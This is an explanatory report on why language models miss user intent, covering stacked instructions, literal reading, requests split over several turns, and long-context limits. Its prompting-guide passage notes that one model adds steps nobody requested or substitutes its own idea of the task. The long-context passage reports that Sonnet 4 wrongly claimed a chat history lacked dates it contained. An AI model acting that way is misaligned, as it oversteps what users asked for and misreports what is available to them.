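If a model follows each instruction with probability p, and its failures are independent, it follows all n of them with probability pⁿ. This falls quickly even when p is high:

| Success on each instruction | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 20 | All of 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 45% |

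This formula gives about 21%, the figure in *When Instructions Multiply*, for a model that follows each of ten instructions 86% of the time. In that paper, the success rate on individual instructions stayed fairly steady as the number of instructions grew, while the share of answers that followed every instruction kept falling. Much of that decline therefore comes from multiplying the individual success rates.

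Instructions can also interfere with each other. Gemini 1.5 Pro obeyed a limit on characters per line 99% of the time when that was the only instruction, and Claude 3.5 did so 97% of the time. With five other instructions, the rates fell to 20% and 2%. Both models are old, but a steady average can still hide a sharp drop in compliance with one instruction, which may be the one the user cares about most.

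Models differ more clearly when they are given more instructions. In IFScale, a 2025 test, 20 models had to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words. Kutomanov reports that the best model included 68% of the words when given 500. Reasoning models such as o3 were nearly perfect up to a certain number of words and then deteriorated fast. GPT-4.1 declined steadily from the start, and GPT-4o dropped steeply and then levelled off. The most common error was leaving a word out. At around 150 to 200 instructions, models missed those late in the list noticeably more often than the early ones.

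*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules in a prompt from 10 to 160, along with their format and position. Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one, however the developer presented them. But even a model that follows 95% of its rules would follow all 80 in only 2% of its answers, as the table shows, and many of the other answers could still be useful.

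In all these tests, a model may satisfy an instruction by luck or because it would have done the same thing anyway. Kutomanov's own experiment rules this out by having the model copy a meaningless text and replace certain words according to a list. Every replacement is clearly right or wrong, and common sense doesn't help. GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, could handle 37 or 38 replacement rules at 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

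Models also follow additional instructions less reliably when the task is hard. A 2026 experiment in Kutomanov's survey combined IFEval's format rules with tasks of increasing difficulty. Compliance fell by between 2 and 21%, and by up to half for rules about the end of the answer. Format rules could also make models worse at the task itself. One model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 93% to 27% when it also had to obey a format rule. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90% or more.

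These limits matter for the intent gap because the obvious remedy for an incomplete request is to state more requirements. Each one leaves the model less to guess but gives it another instruction it may fail to follow. GPT-4o met an average of 85% of the requirements in Yang and colleagues' 19-requirement prompts. If the failures were independent, it would have met all 19 in about one output in twenty. A request for a team dinner needs fewer conditions, and a current model should manage six, but a company's standing instructions for a customer-service agent can need that many. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting complex tasks into smaller ones with shorter instructions. Instructions that arrive over several turns cause further trouble.

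### The same request in different words

A model that understands what a user wants should give the same answer however the user phrases the request, and a different answer when the user wants something different. Kunievsky and Evans (2026) measured this in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*. They generated estimation questions in five areas, including personal finance and travel. Each question had a blank for a key value, such as a person's income in a question about tax, and each of the twelve values that could fill it counted as a separate intent.

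To reword each question without changing its meaning, they translated it through a chain of other languages and back into English. GPT-4.1 filtered out versions whose meaning had shifted, and human reviewers found that the rest largely kept the original meaning. Five open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, then answered each combination of wording and value 25 times, for a total of about 1.77 million answers.

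The answers are numbers, so their variance splits into three shares that add up to one:

$$IS + AS + MU = 1$$

Intent sensitivity (IS) is the share that comes from changes in intent. Articulation sensitivity (AS) comes from changes in wording while the intent stays the same. Model uncertainty (MU) is what remains when the model answers the same prompt several times. Good comprehension means a high IS and an AS near zero.

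Changes in intent explained about 20% of the variance for the two smallest models, LLaMA 3B and 8B, and about 50% for Gemma 12B, Gemma 27B and LLaMA 70B. The gains levelled off beyond 12 billion parameters. LLaMA 70B was the most sensitive to intent in health and transport, while the much smaller Gemma 27B was the most sensitive in logistics, finance and social planning.

The larger models were also more sensitive to wording, so Kunievsky and Evans use an index that is the harmonic mean of IS and the share of explained variation that comes from intent, IS/(IS + AS). A small model with an IS of 0.20 and an AS of 0.02 (made-up values) has a share of 0.91 because its output barely changes with anything, but its index is only 0.33. A larger model with 0.50 and 0.10 has a lower share, 0.83, but a higher index, 0.63. On the real data, the larger models scored higher on the index, but LLaMA 70B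 was only modestly ahead of Gemma 12B.

More parameters don't guarantee better comprehension, at least in the Gemma and LLaMA families. The models differ in training as well as size, and Kunievsky and Evans suspect that training explains part of the result. The smallest models also gave very erratic answers to identical prompts, so a low IS for them may partly reflect inconsistent arithmetic rather than a failure to understand the question.

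This study uses "intent" in a narrow sense. Every prompt states the income, and the study tests whether the model's answer depends on that income rather than on the phrasing. This is a necessary part of understanding people, but it doesn't measure the specification gap. A model could score perfectly and still fail to infer that a team dinner needs a vegetarian option. It could also be consistently wrong, since the measure ignores accuracy. The study doesn't cover the newer reasoning models.

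### The words and the purpose

When a request's wording doesn't match its purpose, a model can follow either. A user who asks for "no seafood restaurants" because a colleague has a shellfish allergy has worded the request badly. A model that takes the request literally could book a Thai restaurant that puts shrimp paste in every dish. A model that tries to infer the purpose might suspect an allergy and check the menu, or might wrongly conclude that the user wants somewhere cheap.

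Some simple arithmetic shows when each approach works better. Let w be the share of requests whose words match what the user wants. A literal reader succeeds on exactly those. A purposive reader repairs a share r of the badly worded requests but spoils a share f of the good ones by reading too much into them, so it succeeds at a rate of

$$w(1 - f) + (1 - w)\,r$$

With r at 50% and f at 10%, a casual user whose words are right 60% of the time does better with the purposive reader, by 74% to 60%. A developer who has tested a prompt for weeks, and whose words are right 95% of the time, does better with the literal one, by 95% to 88%. A more capable model could suit both users. If r rose to 80% and f fell to 2%, even the developer would do better with the purposive reader, by 97% to 95%. However, the limit on guessing restricts how high r can go, and developers also value predictable behaviour.

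Better instruction following may explain why literal reading increased in 2025 while models were becoming more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* tells developers that the model follows instructions "more closely and more literally" than earlier ones, which inferred intent more freely. Prompts that worked before may fail because GPT-4.1 picks up implicit rules less readily. OpenAI adds that one firm, clear sentence is almost always enough to correct the model's behavior.

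Developers then had to write some instructions that seem almost too obvious to state. For coding agents, OpenAI recommends telling the model to keep going until it has solved the problem, to look things up in the files instead of guessing, and to plan before it acts. Anyone who asks an agent to fix a bug wants at least the first two. Adding these three reminders raised the score on OpenAI's internal version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by close to 20%, so the model already had the ability but didn't use it by default. Vague wording is a related problem. OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide* gives the example "Do not include irrelevant information", which is vague because what counts as irrelevant depends on what the reader needs the answer for, and the instruction leaves that out.

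Anthropic's models changed in the same direction. Its guide to the Claude 4 models warned customers who liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier versions that they might now have to ask for it. *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says more bluntly that the model doesn't extend an instruction from one item to the next or infer requests the user didn't make. It advises users who want the same formatting throughout a document to ask for it in every section, "not just the first one". *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* repeats this, and both guides note that the models are most literal when the developer has set them to think less, which suggests that working out the purpose of an instruction takes some reasoning.

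Anthropic also describes a case in which following instructions more closely makes a product look worse. Developers often tell a model that reviews code to report only serious problems or not to nitpick. Opus 4.8 is better at finding bugs than its predecessors, but it may find the minor ones and leave them out as instructed. In a hypothetical program with 20 bugs, five of them serious, an older model finds ten and reports nine because it only partly follows the instruction. The new model finds 16, including all the serious ones, and reports five. The share of bugs found rises from 50% to 80%, but the share reported falls from 45% to 25%. The new model has narrowed the intent gap if the developer meant the instruction literally, but widened it if "don't nitpick" was a loose way of asking for fewer comments about spacing.

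Giving the reason for an instruction avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* contrasts a bare ban on ellipses with one that explains that a speech engine will read the text aloud and can't pronounce them. The model can work out from the explanation what else to avoid. In the dinner example, "One of us has a shellfish allergy" also lets the model work this out, and it takes no more effort to write than "no seafood restaurants".

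The trend hasn't continued consistently. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that this later model may still take "only report high-severity issues" literally, but can also add steps nobody requested or substitute its own idea of the task. It checks its own work unprompted, so the reminders to double-check that helped older models now make it check too much. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that a brief instruction can steer most behaviours without listing each one. Developers say little about how they measure any of this. A company's guide to its own product is hardly neutral, though these guides do describe faults that the company would have commercial reasons to leave out.

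No single default suits everyone. According to Anthropic's guide, when a user asks "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them even though the user wanted it to make them. The guide offers developers two opposite instructions, one telling the model to infer the most useful action and go ahead, and the other telling it to hold back unless the user has clearly asked for changes. GPT-6.2 Astra tends to hold back. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, it may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear.

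OpenAI and Anthropic recommend similar rules for developers who want fewer interruptions. OpenAI's sample prompt tells the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and carry on, but to stop for a significant change of scope or before anything irreversible. Anthropic's tells the model to check in only when different readings would lead to materially different work. If the request seems mistaken, Anthropic's prompt has the model say so in a sentence and then do the task as asked. Both prompts leave routine details to the model, but Anthropic's wording better protects a user who meant exactly what they wrote.

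As models get better at following stated instructions, more of the remaining gap comes from what people don't know to state. *A field guide to Claude Fable 5*, a post on Anthropic's Claude blog, describes Fable as the first model whose work is limited by the writer's own ability to clarify what is still unknown. This is one person's impression, published by the company that sells the model. The post adds that planning ahead isn't always enough, because unknowns can turn up deep in the work or show that the problem needs a completely different approach.

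## Requests that arrive in pieces or change during a conversation

Many people don't finish a request before they send it. They type "Book somewhere for the team dinner on Thursday", read the reply, and then add in separate messages that there are eight of them, that one doesn't eat meat and that the place has to be near the office. Models often do much worse when details arrive this way than when the user gives the same information in a single message.

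### The same request, whole and in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, the main study of this loss, split 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. The first piece gives the general aim, and each later piece adds one detail. In one arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the user wants to know how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then mentions his sister, the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages.

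Each model received the instructions in three formats: the original wording, all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list, and one piece per message from a simulated user. The list is a control, because models would do badly with it too if splitting the instructions had lost information or made them hard to read. Nobody told the models that more details would follow.

The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school arithmetic problems, describing a table in a sentence, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. They ran each model ten times on each instruction in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. On average, models lost 39% of their score when the pieces came one at a time, but only about 5% when the same pieces came together. Scores fell further in the piece-by-piece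 conversations even though models had extra chances to succeed, since a correct answer at any point counted.

The following table gives the share of its original score that each model kept, with the weakest model at the top:

| Model | Pieces in one list | Pieces over several messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 63% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 92% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 99% | 62% |
| o3 | 98% | 64% |
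| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 104% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 65% |

Capability helped a little at most. The five strongest of the 15 models kept 62% of their scores on average, and the five weakest kept 57%. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, did no better than the rest. Results also varied a lot by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 78.0 to 65.6 on Python functions and from 95.4 to 33.3 on tool calls.

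The researchers also asked whether models become less able in conversation or merely less consistent. For each instruction they took the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores over its ten runs and defined

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}, \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

When a request was spread over a conversation instead of given all at once, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same instruction ended up about 50 points apart. The researchers conclude that models mostly keep their ability but become erratic. However, aptitude is a generous measure, because on a task with a right answer, a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten gets full marks, while a user who sends the request once will probably get a failure.

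Lowering the randomness in how a model picks its words doesn't fix its unreliability in conversation. With complete instructions, lowering it cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In conversation, unreliability stayed at around 30 points even with randomness at its minimum for both the model and the simulated user.

In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces, which is less extreme than sending one piece per message, was enough to make both models unreliable. Splitting it further made little difference. The simulated user was also more helpful than many real ones, since it always supplied every piece eventually and stayed on topic.

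*ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on real follow-up questions, which patients had asked verified physicians on Reddit. The models received each patient's questions in order, and GPT-4o scored each answer against the physician's. GPT-5 started highest, at 75.2 out of 100, and had dropped 16.2 points by the third question. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped 25 points from 72.3, and the models that started lower declined less. The conversation itself may explain only part of the decline, because later questions may be harder and the patients were replying to a physician, not to the model.

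### Why early assumptions stay

When the assistant produces its answer to message number t, its context window contains

$$C_t = (u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, \dots, u_t)$$

where each u is a message from the user and each a is one of the assistant's own replies. A complete request has no earlier replies in it, and those replies seem to cause much of the trouble.

Suppose the assistant answers the first message about the dinner by proposing a steakhouse table for six at eight o'clock, having made up both the number and the time. The user writes "there are eight of us", and the assistant changes the number but keeps the steakhouse and the time. When the user adds that one colleague doesn't eat meat, the assistant finds a salad on the steakhouse's menu. If it had read the three messages together, it would probably have chosen a different restaurant. Instead it keeps amending its first proposal, which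 now looks like part of the user's request.

In the conversations studied, models proposed full answers too early, filling gaps in the request with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those answers. They also gave more weight to the first and last messages than to the ones in between. Long replies made the results worse because they contained more assumptions. This may be why reasoning models, whose replies were 33% longer on average, did no better.

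Repeating the user's details at the end of a conversation helps only partly. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the details in a single list, 59.1 when they came one by one, and 76.6 when they came one by one and the user then sent the whole list. That last message contained everything GPT-4o needed, so the earlier conversation must account for the remaining 14-point gap.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *MAIGO*. They took finished conversations with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, deleted all of the model's earlier replies, kept the user's messages and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose from 17% to 54% on tool calls and from 60% to 78% on arithmetic. It rose by about five points each on database queries and Python functions, though the Python gain could be chance.

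Deleting the replies also shortens the text, and length can hurt performance by itself. But these conversations are typically under 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so length is unlikely to explain much. The earlier replies don't fully explain the errors either, because without them the model still got only 54% of tool calls right, compared with 82% from a complete request.

### The argument that scaling cannot help

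Liu and colleagues interpret the same benchmark differently. They argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap. Some steps in their argument are stronger than others.

When users leave out details, the uncertainty about their intent, H(I | C), stays high however good the reader is. At least in this benchmark, that is true of the first message but not the last. Suppose the first message leaves eight equally likely intents, or three bits of uncertainty, and each of three further messages rules out half of those that remain. The uncertainty falls to two bits, then one, then zero. In the benchmark, the user has always revealed every piece by the end, and the models' scores with the bulleted list show that they can use the pieces.

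Their next argument is that an uncertain model falls back on the typical user, and that a larger model only learns that user more precisely. This plausibly explains the early guesses, but most of the benchmark's tasks have one right answer for everybody. For example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and loses eight to melting, so he needs five hours to reach 60. A model that answered "three hours" before it heard about the melting needed to drop that guess and recalculate when the last detail arrived. Its mistake had nothing to do with misjudging an unusual user, and the argument doesn't show that a more capable model can't learn to recalculate.

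The last step is empirical and rests on the nearly constant relative loss of about 60% that Liu and colleagues report. The original results show that this figure is the share of the score that models kept. The 15 models kept 61% on average, consistent with the 39% loss reported in the original study. Zheng and colleagues also read the figure as a ratio of the two scores. The share kept isn't very constant either, ranging from 51% to 66%.

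The corrected figure still gives some support to a weaker claim. A wide range of models lost between a third and a half of their scores, and the best models of early 2025 had barely narrowed the gap. The cause could be a limit on what scaling can do, but it could equally be similar training, since developers mostly trained these models to answer the current message well.

Liu and colleagues concede that the model usually has the facts but fails to work out how the user means them to apply. They also tried Mem0, a system that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them when needed. It raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6 to 56.5, as one would expect if the facts were already in the context window. The limit on guessing doesn't apply here because the model is failing to use information it already has.

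### Rewriting the conversation

Liu and colleagues' remedy works fairly well, whether or not their theory is right. They put a second model call, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant then answers that request without seeing the conversation.

To guide the mediator, another model compares failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests and draws up a short list of rules. Five examples per task were enough. The results, averaged over Python functions, database queries, tool calls and arithmetic, were as follows:

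| Model | Complete request | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator | Share of loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

Tool calls improved most. GPT-5.2 went from 35.6 to 76.2 on them, but only from 49.4 to 64.5 on database queries.

Liu and colleagues present the mediator as a way to learn how a particular user talks, but their sample rules would suit almost any user. One rule is to collect the numbers and details that the user gave and ignore the AI's replies. Another is to put events in order and end with the question. Since the mediator reads the same conversation as the assistant and adds only general advice, its success is further evidence that the conversation already contained what the assistant needed.

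Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *SeDT* without a rewrite. They scored each of the user's earlier messages for relevance to the final goal, labelled the messages accordingly and showed the model the labelled history before its last answer. This improved the models' average scores in all nine combinations of three older models and three tasks.

A mediator adds time and expense to every turn. It can also misread the conversation, in which case the assistant receives a clear and complete request for the wrong thing and can't check it against the user's original words.

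### When the user changes their mind

In the examples so far, the user's intent stayed the same while the details came in. Users also change their minds. Someone making a booking might write "Could we do Friday instead?" and then "No, leave it at Thursday." The earlier mention of Friday should then have no effect on the booking.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called Intent-Eval, which takes 414 tasks from the earlier benchmark and picks one requirement in each that a user might want to change. In one example, four bags cost $300, and the user considers buying two instead, for $150. The simulated user reveals the task in pieces and then does one of four things: carries on as normal, asks two questions that clarify the requirement, proposes the change and rejects it, or proposes the change and accepts it, which is the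 only case where the right answer changes.

The table below averages the four kinds of task for six of the eight models, and its last row gives the benchmark's overall figures:

| Model | Complete request | In pieces | With clarification | Change accepted | Change rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 64 | 61 | 60 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98 | 63 | 53 | 46 | 60 |
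| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 | 62 | 54 | 62 | 59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96 | 56 | 56 | 51 | 54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 49 | 46 | 44 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 34 | 32 | 26 | 24 |
| All eight models | 92 | 55 | 51 | 50 | 47 |

The first four models, all from 2026, still lose more than 29 points when a request comes in pieces. But they keep between 59% and 68% of their scores, compared with 56% for Qwen3-8B and 47% for Llama 3.1 8B, the two small models. When a proposal is rejected, three of the four lose another two or three points and GPT-5.6 Luna loses nine, while Llama loses more than ten and Qwen loses 18. Greater capability therefore seems to narrow this part of the gap, though slowly.

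The results are most encouraging in programming. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored at least 85% on Python functions in every kind of conversation, close to their scores with complete requests. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may explain this, since programmers revise their requests all the time. Not every new model did this well. On the same tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 99% to 44% when the user accepted a new name for the function, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to 58% when the user only asked for clarification.

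Some of the scores probably reflect the test more than the models. On database queries, five models from four developers all got either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks right when the request came in pieces. Models with such different abilities would hardly score so closely unless they all failed certain tasks in this format. The test also counts only the final reply, so a model that wrote the right query earlier and didn't repeat it might get no credit.

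Some of the confusion remained when Chen and colleagues put the complete task, the proposed change and the user's decision into a single message. Compared with stating the same task directly, this lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the user accepted the change and by 7.5 points when the user rejected it. The revised tasks were no harder than the original ones, since models did about equally well on both when a message stated them directly.

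Chen and colleagues suspect that models treat everything the user has mentioned as still in force. To check, they looked at tasks that a model got right in the ordinary conversation but wrong after a proposal. After a rejection, 60% of these new errors contained the rejected content, so the explanation covers most of them. After an acceptance, it covers only the 31% that contained the old requirement the user had replaced.

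More discussion lowered accuracy. After four rounds in which the user proposed a change and then rejected it, average accuracy across four of the models was 20.8 points lower than in the ordinary conversation. Four rounds of harmless clarification lowered it by 8.1 points. These results complicate the advice to ask clarifying questions, because every exchange adds text that a model may later misread. They don't overturn that advice, because the clarification in these tests gave the model no information it lacked.

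### New requirements that break old ones

A user can also add requests while the earlier ones still apply. Software development mostly works this way. Each new request is clear and complete, but the program must also keep doing what it did before.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, gave six models 542 small Python tasks and followed each with the same seven requests: check for invalid input, accept numbers written as text, store results for reuse, add a feature, reorganise the code, keep usage statistics and make it faster. After every reply, Ma and colleagues reran the original task's tests.

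All six models passed a smaller share of the tests at the end than at the start, and between 40% and 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had worked. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4%, DeepSeek-V3's from 87.6% to 75.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 76.1% to 31.6%. The largest losses usually came early, when the user asked for checks on the input or for more types of input.

Strong models kept much more of their initial score here than weak ones did. DeepSeek-V3 kept 87% and Llama kept 42%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each lost some of their score on nearly half of the tasks they had solved perfectly at the start, but they ended with a program that failed every test on only 2 to 3% of those tasks. None of the six models is recent, so current ones may well do better.

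Four of the researchers classified 384 of the failures by hand. In 56% the new code conflicted with an earlier requirement, and in 21% the model seemed to have lost track of something. The most common fault was excessive checking. For example, the user asks for a function to reject invalid input, and the model adds a check that also rejects an empty list, which the original function handled correctly. A longer memory of the conversation wouldn't prevent this, because the model has to detect that the new check conflicts with the old behaviour.

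The results of two remedies support this. One reminded the model of all the earlier requirements before each new request, and it didn't help every model. The other ran the tests after each reply. If fewer passed than before, it gave the model its last working version and let it try once more. This helped all six models. DeepSeek-V3's final score rose from 75.8% to 87.9%, and Llama's from 31.6% to 47.3%. But it only works where tests exist, and people don't write tests for tasks like planning a team dinner.

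The setup exaggerates the problem somewhat. Every task received the same seven requests so that models could be compared fairly, even when a request made little sense for the task, such as storing results for a two-line function.

### Training models to recover

A model that handles a request well as a bulleted list but badly when it is spread over a conversation already has the ability it needs. Several groups have therefore used the model's output from the first case to train it for the second, a method called self-distillation.

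Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, did this in two stages, using arithmetic problems. First they trained each model on sample conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail, and answers only when it has everything. After this stage models held back too much. In the second stage, two copies of the same model look at the same problem. The teacher copy reads the pieces as a list. The student copy reads them as a conversation that includes its own earlier replies. For each word of an answer the teacher has written, both copies assign probabilities to what could come next, and training reduces the difference between them:

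$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} D_{JS}\bigl(p_k^{\text{list}},\; p_k^{\text{conversation}}\bigr)$$

Here n is the length of the answer in tokens, and $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Training changes only the student, which learns to answer at the end of a messy conversation as it would have answered a tidy list.

For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy in conversation rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as the 71.5% it originally achieved with the list. The first stage alone raised accuracy to 55.6%. When the second stage used prewritten replies instead of the student's own, accuracy was 60.0%, so the student's practice on its own conversations matters. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method recovered 75% to 100% of the lost accuracy. Conversations with four of the five also became shorter, because the models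 stopped writing long answers to questions they couldn't yet answer.

This result is direct evidence against the claim that better training can't close the gap. The teacher was no more capable than the student and had no more information, so the improvement was in how the model handled a conversation.

The method lowered the score of the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, by 7.6 points on the list format. The test had only about a hundred problems, and the simulated user always cooperated. In a preliminary check where the user gave false numbers and corrected them later, the trained Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as with a cooperative user. After brief extra training, the models also did much better on database queries and tool calls. Part of the gain on tool calls came from learning the strict answer format, since two models ended up beating their earlier scores on complete requests.

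Zheng and colleagues trained the model's replies in the middle of the conversation as well as its final answer. For the middle replies, the teacher copy of the model is given the user's messages so far but none of the assistant's, so the student learns to reply as if it had never made its earlier assumptions. Qwen2.5-7B's average on four kinds of task in conversation rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, which closed half the gap with its score on complete requests. That score hardly changed (79.3% to 78.6%). Training with rewards for correct answers, the more usual approach, reached 55.2% in conversation with the same number of steps. On tool calls, the trained model's score rose from 18% to 47%, still far below the 82% it scored with complete requests.

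Changes of mind are harder to train for than requests that arrive in pieces. In the Intent-Eval study, the teacher copy of the model reads a complete statement of the task as it stands after the user's decision, while the student reads the whole conversation. Average accuracy for four models rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. Accuracy rose 13 points when the request only came in pieces and seven points when the user had rejected a change. For rejected changes, ordinary training on sample conversations did slightly better (39.1% compared with 38.6%). Qwen3-8B's accuracy on arithmetic problems with a rejected change fell from 38% to 23%.

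## Longer context

A larger context window would have helped little in those experiments because the conversations were short. It helps when the missing detail is in a document outside the conversation that the model can also read, such as last month's email or the company's expenses policy.

In 2020, GPT-3 could read about 2,000 tokens at once. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of a million tokens for that model, which is no longer OpenAI's newest. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who chat with an assistant for six months, and their histories average about 163,000 tokens. A million tokens would hold about three years of such chats, so window size is no longer the main obstacle for most personal requests.

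### What a long history can settle

The one-line dinner request left four readings: an ordinary table (50%), a private room (25%), a bar that serves food (15%) and a meeting room with catering (10%). Suppose the context window also contains the user's recent work messages. In one, the building manager says the office closes at six on Thursdays, which rules out the meeting room. In another, the user complains that nobody could hear anything at the bar last time, which more or less rules out the bar. If neither message bears on the other two readings, the probability of the ordinary table rises to 50/75, or 67%, and the uncertainty falls from 1.74 bits to 0.92.

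A third message could reverse the guess by showing that the team's manager plans to announce a reorganisation over dinner and doesn't want strangers to overhear. That rules out the ordinary table too, leaving only the private room, which the assistant would never have picked from the request alone. The assistant can now choose it without asking a question.

Documents and examples do similar work. The expenses policy settles the price limit, and three old invitations show how the user likes to word them. If D is the added text, the uncertainty it removes, averaged over everything D might contain, is

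$$H(I \mid C) - H(I \mid C, D) \ge 0$$

An ideal reader therefore never loses by reading more, on average. Real models do lose, and often by a lot.

### Reading more and using less

A model decides which parts of its window matter through a mechanism called attention. In simplified form, one attention step gives every token a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. If one relevant token has a score of s and n irrelevant ones have a score of zero, the relevant token's share is

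$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n}$$

A relevant token with a score of 8 gets 75% of the attention among 1,000 irrelevant tokens that score 0, but only 3% among 100,000. Getting back to 75% would require raising its score by ln(100), or about 4.6. Similar passages also reduce its share. Among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, a second token with a score of 8 would cut the first one's share from 75% to 43%. Real models combine many attention steps and can learn to widen the gap between relevant and irrelevant scores, so this arithmetic shows why longer contexts are harder for them but doesn't set a limit on what they can do.

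Scores tend to be high when the question and the passage share words. A search for "team dinner" finds a message that contains those words. The building manager's message about closing at six contains neither word, and a reader can see that it's relevant only by working out that people can't eat at seven in a locked office.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) introduces a test of this difficulty. In the usual long-context test, the model answers a question about one sentence (the needle) hidden in a long irrelevant text (the haystack), and the question often uses the same words as the needle. NoLiMa removes the shared words. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

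On NoLiMa, GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its context window at the time. Most of the 13 models did worse, falling below half of their short-text scores at that length. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions need outside knowledge, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a lack of shared words between question and text. But lack of knowledge can't explain the decline with length, because the models answered the same kinds of question well when the text was short.

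*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) shows that the effect of longer text depends heavily on the type of question. As the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the small model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86.4% to 77.0% on an ordinary question-answering task, but from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa. The paper's method, which adjusts how the model encodes word positions depending on the question, raised the NoLiMa scores to 56.5% and 29.1%. The model still lost about half of its score between the two lengths.

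### Position and distraction

Early work focused on where the relevant passage appeared in the input. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper, found that models used information best at the start or end of a long input and worst in the middle. GPT-3.5 could do worse when the answer was in the middle of a set of documents than when it was given no documents.

The needle's position now looks like a smaller part of the problem. On NoLiMa's harder questions, the length of the text mattered more than where the needle was. Chroma tested 18 models with needles at 11 positions and found no notable difference between positions. However, when models had to copy thousands of repeated words with one odd word among them, they placed the odd word correctly most often if it came near the beginning.

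Passages similar to the question lower scores more than unrelated ones. In one of Chroma's tests, the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the distractors included advice from a professor and advice the speaker no longer agreed with. Even one distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. *UNREAL* (2026) confirms on NoLiMa that passages retrieved for their similarity to the question interfere more than the same number of random passages. A user's own history is full of similar passages. Someone who has organised ten team dinners has ten sets of messages about numbers, dates and allergies, and only one set is about the dinner in question.

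Chroma's experiment most relevant to personal assistants used 306 questions about a user's past chats. Models received either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better with only the relevant parts. Letting models reason before answering improved results with both versions but didn't close the gap between them. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had some of the largest gaps, partly because they tended to decline to answer when unsure. For example, when asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history didn't include the dates.

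No product can match the 300-token extracts, because somebody who knew the question had already picked the right passages. Chroma also sells technology for selecting text, so the result suits its business. But *UNREAL* found something similar without hand-picked extracts. On a set of long-document tasks, answers were better with selected text than with the full documents, at every amount tested.

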